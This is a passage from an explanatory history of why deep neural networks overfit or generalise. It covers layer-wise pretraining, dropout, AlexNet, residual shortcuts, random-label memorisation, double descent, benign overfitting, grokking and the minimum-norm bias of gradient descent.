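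The evidence that the new starting weights help is stronger than the evidence for any simple explanation of why. In the tanh networks, signals shrank as they travelled in either direction, so the gradients on the weights started at roughly the same size in every layer. Soon after training began, the pattern in the backward signal also reversed. Glorot and Bengio say that many of their observations remain unexplained.

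Scarce data also reduced accuracy considerably. The best kind of tanh network, trained on only 100,000 of the shape images, misclassified 50.47 per cent of new ones. A support vector machine, a leading rival method, did worse on the same images, at 59.47 per cent. These figures don't show how much of the network's error was overfitting, because nobody knows how well the best possible method would have done with 100,000 images.

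### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method that made deep networks trainable. They trained the first layer on its own, without labels, to capture the main patterns in the inputs. They then froze it, used its outputs to train the second layer in the same way, and repeated this for each later layer. Finally they trained the whole network on labelled examples. One later variant trained each layer to help reconstruct an input from a partly blanked-out copy.

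Erhan and colleagues compared networks with and without this pretraining on MNIST, using up to 400 random starts for each design. Without pretraining, the test error rose beyond two hidden layers, and they could not effectively train networks with five. With pretraining, the error fell steadily up to four hidden layers but rose again at five. Pretraining also helped shallow networks, reducing the average test error with two hidden layers from 1.77 to 1.37 per cent.

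Researchers disagreed about why pretraining helped. It might help the optimiser reach a lower training error, or it might act as a regulariser, steering training towards weights that fit the training data no better but generalise better. In 2007, Bengio and colleagues favoured the first explanation. They limited the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that it could not fit the training data by itself, and found that pretrained networks had lower training error as well as lower test error. But they had used early stopping. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, the pretrained networks had higher training error than networks without pretraining, but still had lower test error. In the 2007 experiment, early stopping may have halted the networks without pretraining before they finished fitting the data.

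Further results also suggested that pretraining acts as a regulariser. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, the pretrained ones had lower test loss. Pretraining made networks with very small layers worse, as expected if it further restricts networks that already have too little capacity. Starting two-layer networks from random weights with the same spread of sizes as the pretrained weights gave an error of 1.69 per cent, only slightly better than the 1.77 per cent from the usual random initialisation. The size of the pretrained weights therefore did not explain the benefit of pretraining.

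They then trained on a practically unlimited supply of distorted digits. A regulariser normally helps less as data accumulate, and the best amount of weight decay in this experiment was zero. But the advantage of pretraining did not fade, even after millions of examples. A pretrained network with one hidden layer also had lower error on the examples it had trained on, as expected if pretraining helps optimisation.

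Erhan and colleagues concluded that the two accounts are compatible. Pretraining puts the weights in a region that gradient descent does not later leave. When data are scarce, that region contains solutions that generalise better, and when data are plentiful, it contains solutions with lower training and test error. Pretraining therefore solved two different problems. Without it, shallow networks on MNIST overfitted slightly, since the same networks could do better with the same labelled examples, and five-layer networks could hardly be trained.

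A simpler solution came in 2011, when Glorot, Bordes and Bengio replaced the sigmoid with the rectifier in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. The rectifier sets a unit's total input to zero if it is negative and leaves it unchanged if it is positive. Its slope is 1 for positive totals, so active units do not themselves shrink the gradient. With large labelled datasets, deep rectifier networks reached their best performance without pretraining.

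### Dropout

As optimisation improved, large networks could fit their training sets, and overfitting became a bigger concern. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) started from the premise that almost all the weight settings that let a large network fit a small training set do worse on test data than on the training data. This premise is much like the counting argument. They attributed the worse test performance to units that had become useful only in combination with particular other units.

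Dropout breaks up such combinations. Each time the network processes a training example, it leaves out each hidden unit with probability one half. During testing, the network uses all the units but halves their outgoing weights, because about twice as many are active. A layer of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible subsets, so dropout can also be viewed as a way to train an enormous number of networks that share weights, and average their predictions, with little computation.

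Dropout penalises weights that depend on a delicate cancellation. Suppose two hidden units each have the value 1 and the correct output is 1. With outgoing weights of 1 and 1, the test-time output is $\tfrac12(1+1)=1$, which is correct. Weights of 21 and $-19$ also give $\tfrac12(21-19)=1$. During training, dropout keeps both units, only the first, only the second, or neither, with equal probability. The first pair of weights then gives outputs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an average squared error of 0.5. The second pair gives 2, 21, $-19$ and 0, with an average squared error of 200.5, so training with dropout strongly favours the first pair.

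Hinton and colleagues measured these test errors:

| Task | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10,000 test images) | 160 errors | about 130, or 110 when also dropping 20% of pixels |
| TIMIT speech recognition | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Reuters news topics | 31.05% | 29.62% |
| ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) | 48.6% | 42.4% |

Some of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of dropout. The 160 errors on MNIST were the best published result for an ordinary network, and Hinton and colleagues limited the size of the weights as well as adding dropout. For speech and photographs, they chose the design that did best with dropout on validation data, which may have exaggerated its benefit. Even so, dropout helped on every task. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) called overfitting "a serious problem" in deep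 networks with many parameters.

But this overfitting was much milder than one would expect from the counting argument. Without dropout, the ImageNet network still classified 51.4 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The system that won the 2010 competition on the same task did only slightly better, at 52.8 per cent. The network did have some other protection against overfitting, because its weights were limited.

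### AlexNet and data augmentation

Later in 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described the network now known as AlexNet, which beat the previous best results on ImageNet by a wide margin. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on about 1.3 million images, or about 46 parameters per image. Each label was one of 1,000 and so supplied about 10 bits of information, for a total of about 13 million bits. Krizhevsky and colleagues judged this too little to determine so many parameters without considerable overfitting.

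Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main remedies for overfitting. The first was data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples, whose correct labels are already known. They cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and mirrored some of them, which gave up to 2,048 very similar variants of each image. They also varied the colours. These changes build in human knowledge of the task, for example that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Without the patches and mirroring, they reported, the network overfitted substantially, and they would have had to use a much smaller one. The second remedy was dropout in two of the final layers. The network also overfitted substantially without dropout, they reported, but using it roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

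Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no test errors for AlexNet without these remedies, so their account shows that it overfitted but not by how much. The closest measurement is the 6.2-point gain that Hinton and colleagues got from dropout in a similar network. Krizhevsky and colleagues also found that a little weight decay lowered the training error, so a standard remedy for overfitting also helped optimisation.

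### Deeper networks with higher training error

By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalisation, a method that rescales the signals inside each layer during training, had made networks with tens of layers trainable. Adding more layers brought a new failure, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) called degradation in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained plain networks, which are simple stacks of layers, on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had higher training error than the 20-layer one, as well as higher test error, so overfitting did not explain its worse performance.

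Better weights must exist for the deeper network. If a trained 20-layer network is extended with 36 layers that each pass on their input unchanged, the resulting 56-layer network has exactly the same training error. Training by gradient descent did not reach weights that good. Kaiming He and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, where a plain 34-layer network had higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Training three times as long did not remove the problem. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because the gradients they checked were a healthy size. They conjectured that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but left the question open.

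Their remedy was to add shortcuts that carry a signal past a few layers and add it back in. If those layers compute $F(x)$, the block's output is

$$y = F(x)+x.$$

To pass its input on unchanged, such a block only needs to drive the weights in $F$ towards zero, whereas plain layers have to learn to copy. These shortcuts add no weights, so a comparison between networks of the same depth isolates their effect. Validation errors on ImageNet were as follows:

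| Layers | Plain | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports a similar contrast in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times larger in plain networks and 1.51 times larger in those with shortcuts. Shortcuts therefore reduced the problem in these networks but did not remove it.

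He and colleagues also found real overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their 110-layer network with shortcuts had a test error of 6.43 per cent in its best run. A 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1 per cent but a test error of 7.93 per cent. The two networks had similar training errors, so optimisation did not explain the difference. He and colleagues attributed it to using 19.4 million parameters for only 50,000 images. They suggested that stronger regularisation might help but did not try it.

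### How many of the failures were overfitting

The table shows the number of years between an early clear description of each failure and a published remedy. The dates are approximate because people often encountered a failure, or used a remedy, before anyone published it.

| Symptom | Kind | Years until a fix | Fix | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks miss distant connections | Optimisation | 6 (1991–1997) | LSTM | Training curve |
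| Gradients explode and the loss jumps | Optimisation | 19 (1994–2013) | Shrinking long gradients | Training curve |
| Deep sigmoid and tanh networks get stuck | Optimisation | About 20 (mid-1980s–2006) | Pretraining, then better starting weights and rectifiers | Training curve |
| Networks fit small data sets but predict worse than they could | Overfitting | 1–2 for a partial fix, about 25 for dropout | Weight decay, early stopping, pretraining, dropout | Held-out data |
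| AlexNet overfits ImageNet | Overfitting | None: fixed within the project | Data augmentation and dropout | Held-out data |
| Plain networks get worse with more layers | Optimisation | 1 or less (2015) | Shortcuts | Training curve |
| A 1,202-layer network predicts worse than a 110-layer one | Overfitting | None: a smaller network was available | Fewer layers | Held-out data |

Some people argue that early attempts to train neural networks must have failed, through overfitting among other things, and that networks generalise today because researchers found remedies. The history strongly supports the first half of this argument. Deep networks failed for about twenty years, and overfitting was one of the problems. AlexNet's designers considered it serious enough to limit the size of their network. But networks stayed shallow for so long mostly because of optimisation failures, while partial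 remedies for overfitting were available almost from the start.

The optimisation failures may also have hidden some overfitting, because a network that cannot fit its training data is unlikely to overfit them. The 1,202-layer network could overfit only because shortcuts had made it trainable. Poor results were probably also more common than published papers suggest. Erhan and colleagues say that the poor generalisation of deep networks trained from random weights was "frequently observed empirically but rarely reported".

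It is hard to credit today's good generalisation to gradient descent alone or to remedies for overfitting alone. Researchers adopted rectifiers, larger starting weights and shortcut connections mainly to make training work, but each also changes which functions a network tends to learn. All three were already standard when researchers began to test whether large networks would generalise without dropout, weight decay or data augmentation.

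## 2014–2022: networks that fit noise and still predict well

By the mid-2010s researchers could train networks large enough to fit big image collections exactly, and capacity theory no longer matched how those networks behaved. In 2014 Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro widened a network with one hidden layer well past the size at which it fitted all its training images, and the test error kept falling. They argued that something other than size must limit overfitting in such networks. Their experiment did not show how much a network could memorise when the data had no pattern to learn.

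### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then trained the same networks on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and that label stayed the same throughout training. They kept the architecture, optimiser and step sizes the same, and used no explicit regularisation on the random labels. Nothing in an image predicts a random label, so a network can fit such data only by memorising the labels.

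The networks fit the random labels almost perfectly. Their accuracy on test images was then about 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The last three columns of the table show test accuracy after training on the true labels. Augmentation here means random cropping, which Zhang and colleagues did not try on the two fully connected networks.

| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | True labels, no explicit regularisation | With weight decay | With weight decay and augmentation |
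|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.05% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 77.36% | 81.22% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 53.35% | – |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 50.39% | – |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of each image separately or replaced them with random noise. The networks fitted these images too, and started to converge sooner than they had on real photographs with random labels. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.2 per cent of 1.28 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, with no settings adjusted for the task. With dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.18 per cent. Weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting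 random labels on CIFAR-10, so explicit regularisation can prevent memorising, but not reliably.

These results leave capacity theory unable to explain why Inception scored 85.75 per cent in one run and 9.78 per cent in the other. A guarantee that depends only on which functions the network can represent has to cover both runs, so it cannot promise anything better than guessing. One measure of capacity, the Rademacher complexity, is almost a mathematical description of the experiment:

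$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are random labels of $+1$ or $-1$, the functions $h$ give outputs in the same range, and "sup" means we take the function in the class $\mathcal H$ that agrees best with the labels. If the class can fit nearly every random labelling, the value is close to 1, its maximum, and the resulting bound on test error is trivially true.

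Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising needs few weights. A network with one hidden layer of rectifiers and $2n+d$ weights can produce any desired outputs on $n$ different examples of $d$ numbers each. In their proof, they choose a direction along which every example has a different position, and set one hidden unit to switch on just before each example. Only the first unit is active at the first example, so its outgoing weight can supply the right output. Two units are active at the second example, and the second unit's weight corrects the first unit's error there. The same step works for each later example. For CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

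### What explicit regularisation added

On CIFAR-10, a network large enough to memorise anything still predicted well without weight decay, dropout or augmentation. Removing all of these lowered Inception's test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, whereas replacing it with a fully connected network lowered accuracy by more than 30, even though both fitted the training data perfectly. Someone who believes in capacity control therefore can't explain Inception's accuracy by these restraints alone.

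On ImageNet the restraints mattered more:

| Explicit regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy at the end | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% | – |
| Augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% | – |
| Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% | 72.57% |
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% | 63.16% |

With no explicit regularisation, the network still classified 59.8 per cent of test images correctly, about 600 times the rate for guessing. But its error rate was 40 per cent, compared with 22 per cent with regularisation. Two of the runs had been more accurate earlier in training, which is overfitting by the strict definition. The drop in accuracy is slightly exaggerated because Zhang and colleagues used the test set to choose the best point in training.

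They concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. It is unnecessary only in the sense that networks do far better than chance without it, and leaving it out reduced accuracy considerably on ImageNet. The experiment also kept the design features that had made deep networks trainable. Removing one of them, batch normalisation, lowered Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 3.75 points.

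*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) again found that networks trained on random labels reach zero training error but do not generalise. It also pointed out that such experiments had omitted data augmentation, which almost every image system uses. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels from different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images their predictions grew more confident and disagreed more with one another. Twenty networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on new images too.

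The memorising networks disagreed on new images, and their predictions there depended on their starting weights. They therefore could not all have been copying the label of the most similar training image by a shared standard of similarity. This roughly matches the counting argument, in which training picks more or less arbitrarily among the functions that fit the data, but it happened only when the labels contained no pattern.

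### Patterns first, noise later

A network that can memorise might also memorise real data and predict well for some unrelated reason. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues examined whether networks learn real data differently from noise.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 different starting points, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others almost never. The easy ones presumably fit patterns that many examples share. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than expected by chance. With real images and random labels, they varied somewhat more than that, so the network was still using features that the images had in common.

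Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training examples. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted much of the training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. The function also became more intricate. They measured this as the share of validation images that would get a different answer after a change of at most 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. That share rose sharply when the network went from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise.

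So a deep network trained on bad labels does overfit, in the same order that Morgan and Bourlard saw with 64 noisy points in 1990, and stopping early helps for the same reason. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar effect of network size, in that small networks fit mostly the correctly labelled examples and almost none of the mislabelled ones.

Arpit and colleagues also qualified what Zhang and colleagues had said about regularisation. They found that dropout greatly slowed the fitting of random labels at strengths that did not reduce validation accuracy on real data. Even if dropout does not prevent memorising, it can make it slow compared with learning the pattern, which matters when training stops after a fixed time.

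One of their other findings looks less secure now. They reported that networks needed more passes to memorise a larger set of noisy data, with a much smaller slowdown on real data, and took this as evidence that networks extract patterns from real data. Attri and Guth found the opposite trend for noise in wide convolutional networks. The number of passes needed to fit 95 per cent of $n$ examples followed

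$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n},$$

with $b$ near 75,000 for every kind of data they tried. For random labels $a$ was 34.7, so a set of 3,125 images took about 59 passes and the full 50,000 took about 36. For true labels $a$ was 10.3. Part of the explanation may be that a pass through a larger set contains more weight updates. When Attri and Guth adjusted the batch and step sizes to keep the number of updates per pass roughly constant, the advantage of larger sets disappeared for random pixels, though not for random labels. They have no mechanism to offer. Real labels are still much quicker to learn than random ones, so the main conclusion of 2017 stands, but a slowdown with more data is not a reliable sign of memorising.

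### Bad solutions close to good ones

None of these experiments shows that training on correct labels could have produced a network that predicts badly. Networks that fit a correctly labelled training set but predict badly on new data may be rare, or too far from any sensible starting point for training to reach.

Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland went looking for them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the loss with a second term, which rewards the network for getting other examples wrong:

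$$L(\theta)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct label $y$, $D_t$ is the training set, $D_p$ is a separate poison set from the same source, and $\beta$ is the poisoned fraction of each batch. The loss on a poison example is 4.6 when the network assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.01 when it assigns a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent can reduce both terms nearly to zero if the network is large enough.

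They tried this on a collection of house-number photographs with 531,000 extra images available as poison. Test accuracy was 97.1 per cent after ordinary training and 28.2 per cent after poisoned training. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, and apart from the poison they had the same architecture, starting weights and settings.

Huang and colleagues tested how far such solutions lie from the path of ordinary training. They trained a network on a toy problem, two classes of points arranged in a spiral, and saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then started a poisoned run from each set of saved weights. Each one ended at nearby weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on the test, where guessing scores 50. The ordinary run passed near all of these weights and finished at 98.5 per cent.

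Bad fits therefore exist for real networks and real tasks, and gradient descent can reach them if pushed. The experiment doesn't show that unpoisoned training is ever likely to reach one. Huang and colleagues measured the volume of the basin around each solution, the nearby region of weight space where the training loss stays below 0.1. On the house numbers, the basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones, which would make bad solutions very hard to reach by chance.

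Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, extended the test to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found much the same. Poisoning the training set with wrongly labelled extra examples, equal to about 3 per cent of its size, noticeably shrank the basin, with exceptions in some lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 runs. They also measured networks trained on more data with correct labels. Judged by the loss on a small training set, these networks had small basins too, yet they predicted far better than the network with the large basin. A small basin therefore does not imply a bad solution. Fan and colleagues think volume may explain both why ordinary training does not find poisoned networks and why training on 600 digits never yields the excellent network that 60,000 digits would have given.

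### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed how the old U-shaped curve could describe some models but not the largest ones. They trained models of increasing size on the same data. Test error first followed the U, then peaked at the interpolation threshold, where a model is only just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond that it fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. They named the whole curve "double descent".

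Belkin and colleagues' clearest example is a network whose first layer is a set of fixed random features, so training sets only the output weights. On 10,000 handwritten digits, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. At that size, generally only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and those weights may be extreme. With more features, many sets fit exactly, and they always chose the one with the smallest weights. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced their measure of weight size from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

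Researchers had seen this pattern in linear models since 1989. The new contribution was evidence that ordinary networks, with every layer trained, behave similarly. For a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), or one for each pairing of example and class.

The curve is better established than the explanation for its second descent. Belkin and colleagues attribute the fall to smaller weights and smoother functions, but their supporting theorem covers only noiseless data. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case that doesn't fit this explanation in a linear model of handwritten digits, where a preprocessing step raised the size of the smallest exact solution from 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Capacity theory has a theorem linking a simple class of functions to a small gap between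 training and test error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no comparable theorem links the simplicity of one particular function to good predictions, so the capacity theorem gives no reason to expect a small-weight solution to predict well just because it is "simple".

The number of weights is also a poor guide to where the peak will be. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion weights to interpolate ImageNet, and inferred that the old U-shaped curve still applied to most networks used on that dataset. But Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with fewer than 30 million weights to 99.53 per cent training accuracy on ImageNet.

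In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced the weight count with a measure that includes the training procedure. The effective model complexity of a procedure $\mathcal T$ is the largest number of examples on which it gets the average training error down to some small value $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{P,\epsilon}(\mathcal T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb E_{S\sim P^n}[\text{training error of }\mathcal T(S)]\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

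*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out a hypothesis about the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Raising this number should lower the test error if it is well below or well above the number of training examples available. If the two are about equal, raising it may lower or increase the test error.

This allows double descent to appear in three ways. Making the network larger raises its effective complexity, which produces the version Belkin and colleagues found. Training longer also raises it, so the test error of a large network on noisy data can fall, rise and then fall again within a single run. Adding data raises the number of examples the procedure has to fit without changing the procedure. A procedure that can fit at most 10,000 examples fits 2,000 easily but 10,000 only barely, and extra data can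 make its predictions worse for a while.

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that Nakkiran and colleagues saw that last effect only in medium-sized networks trained for a fixed number of passes, and could not reproduce it with early stopping. Early stopping also made double descent less pronounced in general.

Wrong labels make the peak much worse. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) compared versions of CIFAR-10 with no added label noise, 10 per cent and 20 per cent, and found that the peak grew as the noise increased. The peak also moved towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit and so raise the interpolation threshold. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* found a peak without added noise on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, although standard labels do contain some mistakes. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization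 and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also reports the second descent, in which larger networks beyond the threshold generalise better, but this is a single-author preprint using small benchmarks.

Double descent makes the old advice to keep networks small look more reasonable. Someone in 1990 who trained a medium-sized network to completion on noisy data could well have been near the peak in test error, where a smaller network would have predicted better. A far larger one might have done better still, but few people had the computing power to find out. Those who did, such as Caruana and colleagues with their 800-unit networks, often used early stopping, which tends to hide the peak.

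### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

To measure the harm from fitting wrong labels exactly, one can fix the proportion of wrong labels, use a method that always interpolates, and let the amount of data grow without limit. Overfitting is "benign" if the error tends to the lowest possible value, "tempered" if it settles at some higher value, and "catastrophic" if it grows without limit or, in classification, approaches the error rate of guessing. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long and colleagues introduced the term "benign overfitting" in 2020, and Neil Mallinar, James Simon and colleagues added the other two categories in 2022. By the strict definition of overfitting, a method in the benign case interpolates but does not overfit in the limit.

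The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. Suppose every input has a definite true label and 10 per cent of the training labels are flipped at random. With enough data, the stored example closest to a new input nearly always has the same true label, but the rule copies its stored label, which is wrong one time in ten. The rule's error against the true labels therefore tends to 10 per cent, whereas the best possible rule makes no errors. (The 18 per cent given earlier is its error against noisy new labels.) More data will not help, because each wrong label still sets the prediction in the region around it, however small that region becomes. A vote among the three closest examples would reduce the error to $3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3$, or 2.8 per cent, but that rule no longer interpolates, since an example's two neighbours can outvote it.

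In a simple version of the benign case, each example has a shared feature of $+1$ or $-1$ that always equals its true label, and a private feature of 1 that no other example has. Ten of the 100 training examples have the wrong label. The smallest weights that fit all 100 labels put about 0.79 on the shared feature. The private feature then contributes the remaining 0.21 for a correctly labelled example, and 1.79 in the opposite direction for a mislabelled one. The model has memorised all ten mistakes, but it still classifies every new example correctly, because the new private feature has a weight of zero and the output is 0.79 times the true label.

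Real data have no features that perfectly identify each example, but many weak features together can absorb noise in the same way. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in linear regression that uses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Roughly, the data must vary strongly in far fewer directions than there are examples and weakly in far more, with no small group of the weak directions dominating the rest. The noise then spreads so thinly over the weak directions that it hardly affects new predictions.

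For a related family of models, Mallinar and colleagues found that if the variance of the data along its $k$-th most variable direction falls as $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1, the squared test error tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which is also the lowest achievable error. With $\alpha=2$, interpolating therefore gives twice the lowest achievable error. The overfitting gets closer to benign as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If the variance falls faster than any power of $k$, the overfitting is catastrophic because there are too few weak directions to absorb the noise.

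In tests, deep networks trained until they interpolated noisy labels showed tempered overfitting, while those stopped early showed benign overfitting. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* suggests that interpolating noisy labels does harm because large networks, much like nearest-neighbour methods, predict the wrong label smoothly and confidently in the area around a mislabelled example. Interpolating clean labels often does little harm, but the harm from noisy labels is real and can persist however much data people collect.

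The choice of optimiser can also change the category of overfitting. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear model in which each example combines a shared signal with a private feature useful only for memorising. It compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser for large networks that makes each update equally strong in all the directions the gradient uses. In a simulation with 100 examples and a 45 per cent chance of flipping each label, both methods fitted every label after one step. When the private features lined up along a common direction, ordinary gradient descent ended near chance, while idealised Muon was almost perfect. Ordinary gradient descent did much better when the private features pointed in many directions. Idealised Muon could also fit all the wrong labels and still predict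 well after its first step, then get worse with further training.

### Grokking

In January 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described networks that memorise first and generalise much later, which they called "grokking". They used arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. In their best-known example, they trained a network on half of all possible division problems. Within 1,000 steps it had fitted that half almost perfectly, but it still did little better than guessing on the other half. Its accuracy on the other half became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. When networks are trained on photographs, accuracy on the training images and on unseen images normally improves together.

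During the long period before its predictions improved, the network was overfitting by any reasonable standard, since it later learned to predict almost perfectly from the same data. The training loss was already close to zero, so something other than improving the fit must have kept the weights moving towards the general rule.

Weight decay is the best-understood candidate. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalise. To see how it could work, suppose that memorising adds 1 unit to the sum of squared weights for each example, and that a general method for division adds 2,000 units in total. The table has $97\times96=9{,}312$ entries. With half of them as training data, memorising adds 4,656 units, so weight decay favours the general method once both fit the data. The network still memorises first because memorising is quicker to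 learn. With only 1,000 training examples, memorising adds only 1,000 units, so weight decay favours memorising. Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2023 and confirmed an odd prediction of it: a network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they continued its training on a small enough part of the data.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) produced grokking without weight decay, in networks that at first barely changed their internal features and only later began to learn new ones. Although accuracy jumps during grokking, Fan and colleagues found that the basin around the weights shrank steadily. The network moved from a flat, memorising solution to a sharper one that predicted better, even though flatness is usually associated with good predictions.

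Early stopping can end training before grokking happens. It would have ended the training of Power's network hundreds of thousands of steps too soon, and anyone who used it would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

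## 2017–2026: how gradient descent chooses among solutions

A network that can memorise random labels can still predict well after training on real ones. Limited capacity cannot explain this, but the implicit bias of the training procedure might. Since 2017, theorists have worked out which solutions gradient descent reaches in a series of models. Their results are exact for linear models and become weaker as the models get closer to real networks.

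### The smallest weights that fit

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it has two weights and one training example, with input $(1,2)$ and target 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ fit this example, including $(1,2)$ and $(5,0)$. For the input $(2,-1)$, however, the first pair predicts 0 and the second predicts 10.

With the loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-5)^2$, each step of gradient descent is

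$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(5-w\cdot x)\,x .$$

Every update is a multiple of the input $(1,2)$, so weights that start at zero are always a multiple of $(1,2)$. The only multiple that fits is $(1,2)$ itself. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,1)$ to $(0.75,1.5)$, and each step halves the remaining error.

The same argument works for any number of examples. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the final weights $w$ are one too. Any other exact fit has the form $w+v$, where $v$ contributes nothing to the prediction on any training input. That means $v$ is at right angles to all the inputs and therefore to $w$, so by Pythagoras

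$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent therefore reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). In the example, $(5,0)=(1,2)+(4,-2)$, and their squared norms satisfy $25=5+20$.

The proof assumes a linear model, squared loss, weights that start at zero and steps small enough to converge. It doesn't depend much on the details of the optimiser. *Deep learning* (2021) points out that any procedure reaches the same solution if it fits the data with weights that are a linear combination of the inputs. The starting point does matter, because no update changes the part of the weights at right angles to $(1,2)$. Gradient descent started at $(4,-2)$ therefore ends at $(5,0)$. In general, it ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, according to Vardi's 2022 survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

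This bias can be very useful. Zhang and colleagues computed a minimum-norm fit to the MNIST digits directly, using only the similarities between images, and misclassified 1.2 per cent of the test images. Adding regularisation did not lower the error. They also showed that in a linear model the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, so flatness cannot explain why this solution generalised well.

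But if the correct weights in the small example are $(5,0)$, gradient descent predicts 0 for the input $(2,-1)$ when the right answer is 10, and training for longer will not change the prediction. Its bias towards the minimum-norm solution amounts to assuming that directions absent from the training inputs have no influence on the answer. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) states that the rule generalises if a solution with a small norm describes reality.

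### The widest margin

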